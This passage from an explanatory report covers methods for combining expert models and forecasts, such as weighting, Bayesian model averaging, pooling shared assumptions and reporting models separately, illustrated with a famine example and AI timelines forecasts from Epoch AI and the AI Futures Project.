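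| Direct-effect and corruption experts | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 32% |

The analyst finds the chance that a policy works by adding up the probabilities of the models in which it works. A campaign against corruption can work only in the models in the last two rows, so its chance of working is at most 54%. Ending the political conflict could work in all four models, in which case the decision-maker would not need to know how conflict causes famine.

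The number of candidates can grow exponentially because every group of compatible experts produces one. If all n experts are compatible, there are 2ⁿ − 1 groups, which is 1,023 for ten experts and over a million for twenty. Ten experts who all contradict one another would produce only ten candidates. An expert undecided between several models counts as several experts, which can add more candidates. Alrajeh and colleagues expect the work to be manageable because policymakers usually consult few people and consider few interventions.

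The calculation treats the experts' chances of being right as independent, which is a bigger concern for AI. Experts who learned from the same data are more likely to be right or wrong together.

### Choosing the weights

The probabilities in the famine example depend on how much the decision-maker trusts each expert, and averaging also requires weights. In 2023 Epoch AI asked eight of its staff to weight five models of AI timelines by how likely each one's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate. On average they gave 0.50 to Cotra's model and 0.28 to one by Davidson that treats AI research as a series of trials that have all failed so far. The other three models shared the rest. The combined median for transformative AI was 2089, an estimate that is now out of date.

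The staff's weights for Cotra's model ranged from 0.14 to 0.83. One person's weights imply about a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2050, and another's imply about 41%.

Epoch AI used different formulas to combine forecasts from models and forecasts that people had made by judgement. It averaged the models' probabilities directly, because each model started from different assumptions and its weight represented the chance that those assumptions were true. The forecasters had already taken everything they knew into account, so Epoch AI combined their forecasts with the *geometric mean of odds*. This converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds together, and takes the nth root for n equally weighted forecasts. For forecasts of 2% and 50%, a direct average gives 26% and the geometric mean of odds gives 12.5%. Epoch AI warned that its combined model forecast was sensitive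 to the weights and even more sensitive to the formula.

It also kept the models and the judgements in separate groups, which avoided some double counting. Cotra's personal forecast, for example, came from an updated version of Cotra's own model.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project let each of its forecasters weight three methods of predicting when an automated coder will arrive, based on coding uplift, time horizons and revenue. The project ran each method separately and then mixed the output distributions. Coding uplift got the most weight because the forecasters had a clearer idea of how much uplift an automated coder would bring than of what its time horizon or revenue would be. Time horizons are easier to measure than uplift, and they measure coding ability more directly than revenue does. These reasons are sensible, but they are judgements about the methods, and no record of past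 accuracy supports them.

*Bayesian model averaging* uses such a record. Each model starts with a weight, and the analyst updates it whenever an outcome becomes known:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability the model gave to what happened

If two models start with equal weights, and one assigned a 20% probability to what happened while the other assigned 5%, their new weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Jackson and colleagues report that in weather forecasting this method of updating weights has produced well-calibrated probabilities and narrower ranges than the raw group of models. They consider it promising for AI risk, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, so there are no outcomes to update on. Workshop participants suggested partial substitutes, such as testing one component of a model at a time or checking whether the same inputs matter most when different experts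 supply the numbers, but a model can pass such checks and still be wrong.

Timelines models make some predictions that can be checked early, such as how much AI would be speeding up progress by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues had considered the speedup they later inferred from METR's report very unlikely. If Kokotajlo's distribution gave that speedup a 3% chance and another forecaster's gave it 1%, Bayesian model averaging with equal starting weights would raise the weight on Kokotajlo's to 75%, even though the result was very unlikely under both. The method only compares the models it is given, so it can't show that all of them are wrong. Lifland and colleagues instead looked for faults in their model, but could not reach strong conclusions.

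Forecasts are hard to score on early results. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded AI 2027 in February 2026, averaging by category put progress at 58 to 66% of the predicted pace. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%, though they considered this a worse indicator. An analyst who used these grades to weight AI 2027 against other forecasts would get different weights depending on the method.

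### Pooling a shared assumption once

Averaging models can also understate a shared uncertainty. Suppose four models all give four years to a milestone if investment holds up and eight years if it slumps, and a slump has a 50% chance. If the analyst draws investment separately for each model and averages the four estimates in every run, the average is eight years in only about one run in 16, and its standard deviation is one year. But all four models describe the same world, so a slump would affect them all. With one shared investment draw per run, the chance of eight years is 50% and the standard deviation is two years.

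Analysts should pool a common assumption once, before it enters the models. If two modellers put the chance of an investment slump at 30% and the other two at 70%, the analyst can pool these into 50% and give every model the same draws from that distribution. The analyst then averages the models' results within each draw. This reduces the individual models' errors while preserving the uncertainty about investment.

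Mixing the models' distributions, as the AI Futures Project did, does not shrink the uncertainty in this way. But if each modeller uses a different chance of a slump, the mixture won't show how much of the disagreement is about investment.

Pooling experts' estimates of one assumption works only if the analyst can separate that assumption from the rest of each expert's model. Some experts expect heavy investment because they expect AI to earn enough to repay it. If the analyst replaces their investment figure with a lower pooled one, their estimates of AI progress no longer fit the investment figure. To check for this, the analyst can ask each expert whether learning the true level of investment would change their other answers. If it would, the expert should give a separate set of answers for each level of investment.

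### Reporting the models separately

A combined forecast can hide a disagreement that the decision-maker needs to see. Suppose two equally credible models predict the same milestone, one in three years and the other in fifteen. Their average of nine years seems to leave plenty of time for a safety law that takes five years to put in place. But if the shorter forecast is right, the law will come two years too late.

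The AI Futures Project combines methods but not people. Lifland and colleagues published these August forecasts for the automated coder side by side.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

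Weighting the three forecasts equally would give about a two-thirds chance of reaching the milestone by early 2030. Kokotajlo's figure was about 90%, Halstead's 60% and Lifland's 50%. The three nearly agree on how soon the milestone could come, but their 90% dates are up to 40 years apart. A government preparing for an early arrival can act on the first column without resolving the differences in the others, while one planning a twenty-year programme needs to know why the last column varies so much.

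Reporting each method's result separately can also show whether an estimate is likely to be too high or too low. In November, Lifland and colleagues listed a date for each method and noted that some of the simple extrapolations ignored further speedups from automation. Readers could see that those dates might be too late, which they couldn't have seen from an average.

There is still a good case for publishing a combined figure. Someone deciding how much to spend on a safeguard needs one probability, and a minister who receives three forecasts may choose the one that suits the policy they already prefer. The COVID-19 hub's combined projection was also better calibrated than a typical team's. Publishing each model's results under the same shared draws, with the weights and the combined forecast, would provide a single figure and let anyone who disagreed with the weights change them and recalculate.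 If the models favour different policies, that disagreement should be presented before the average.
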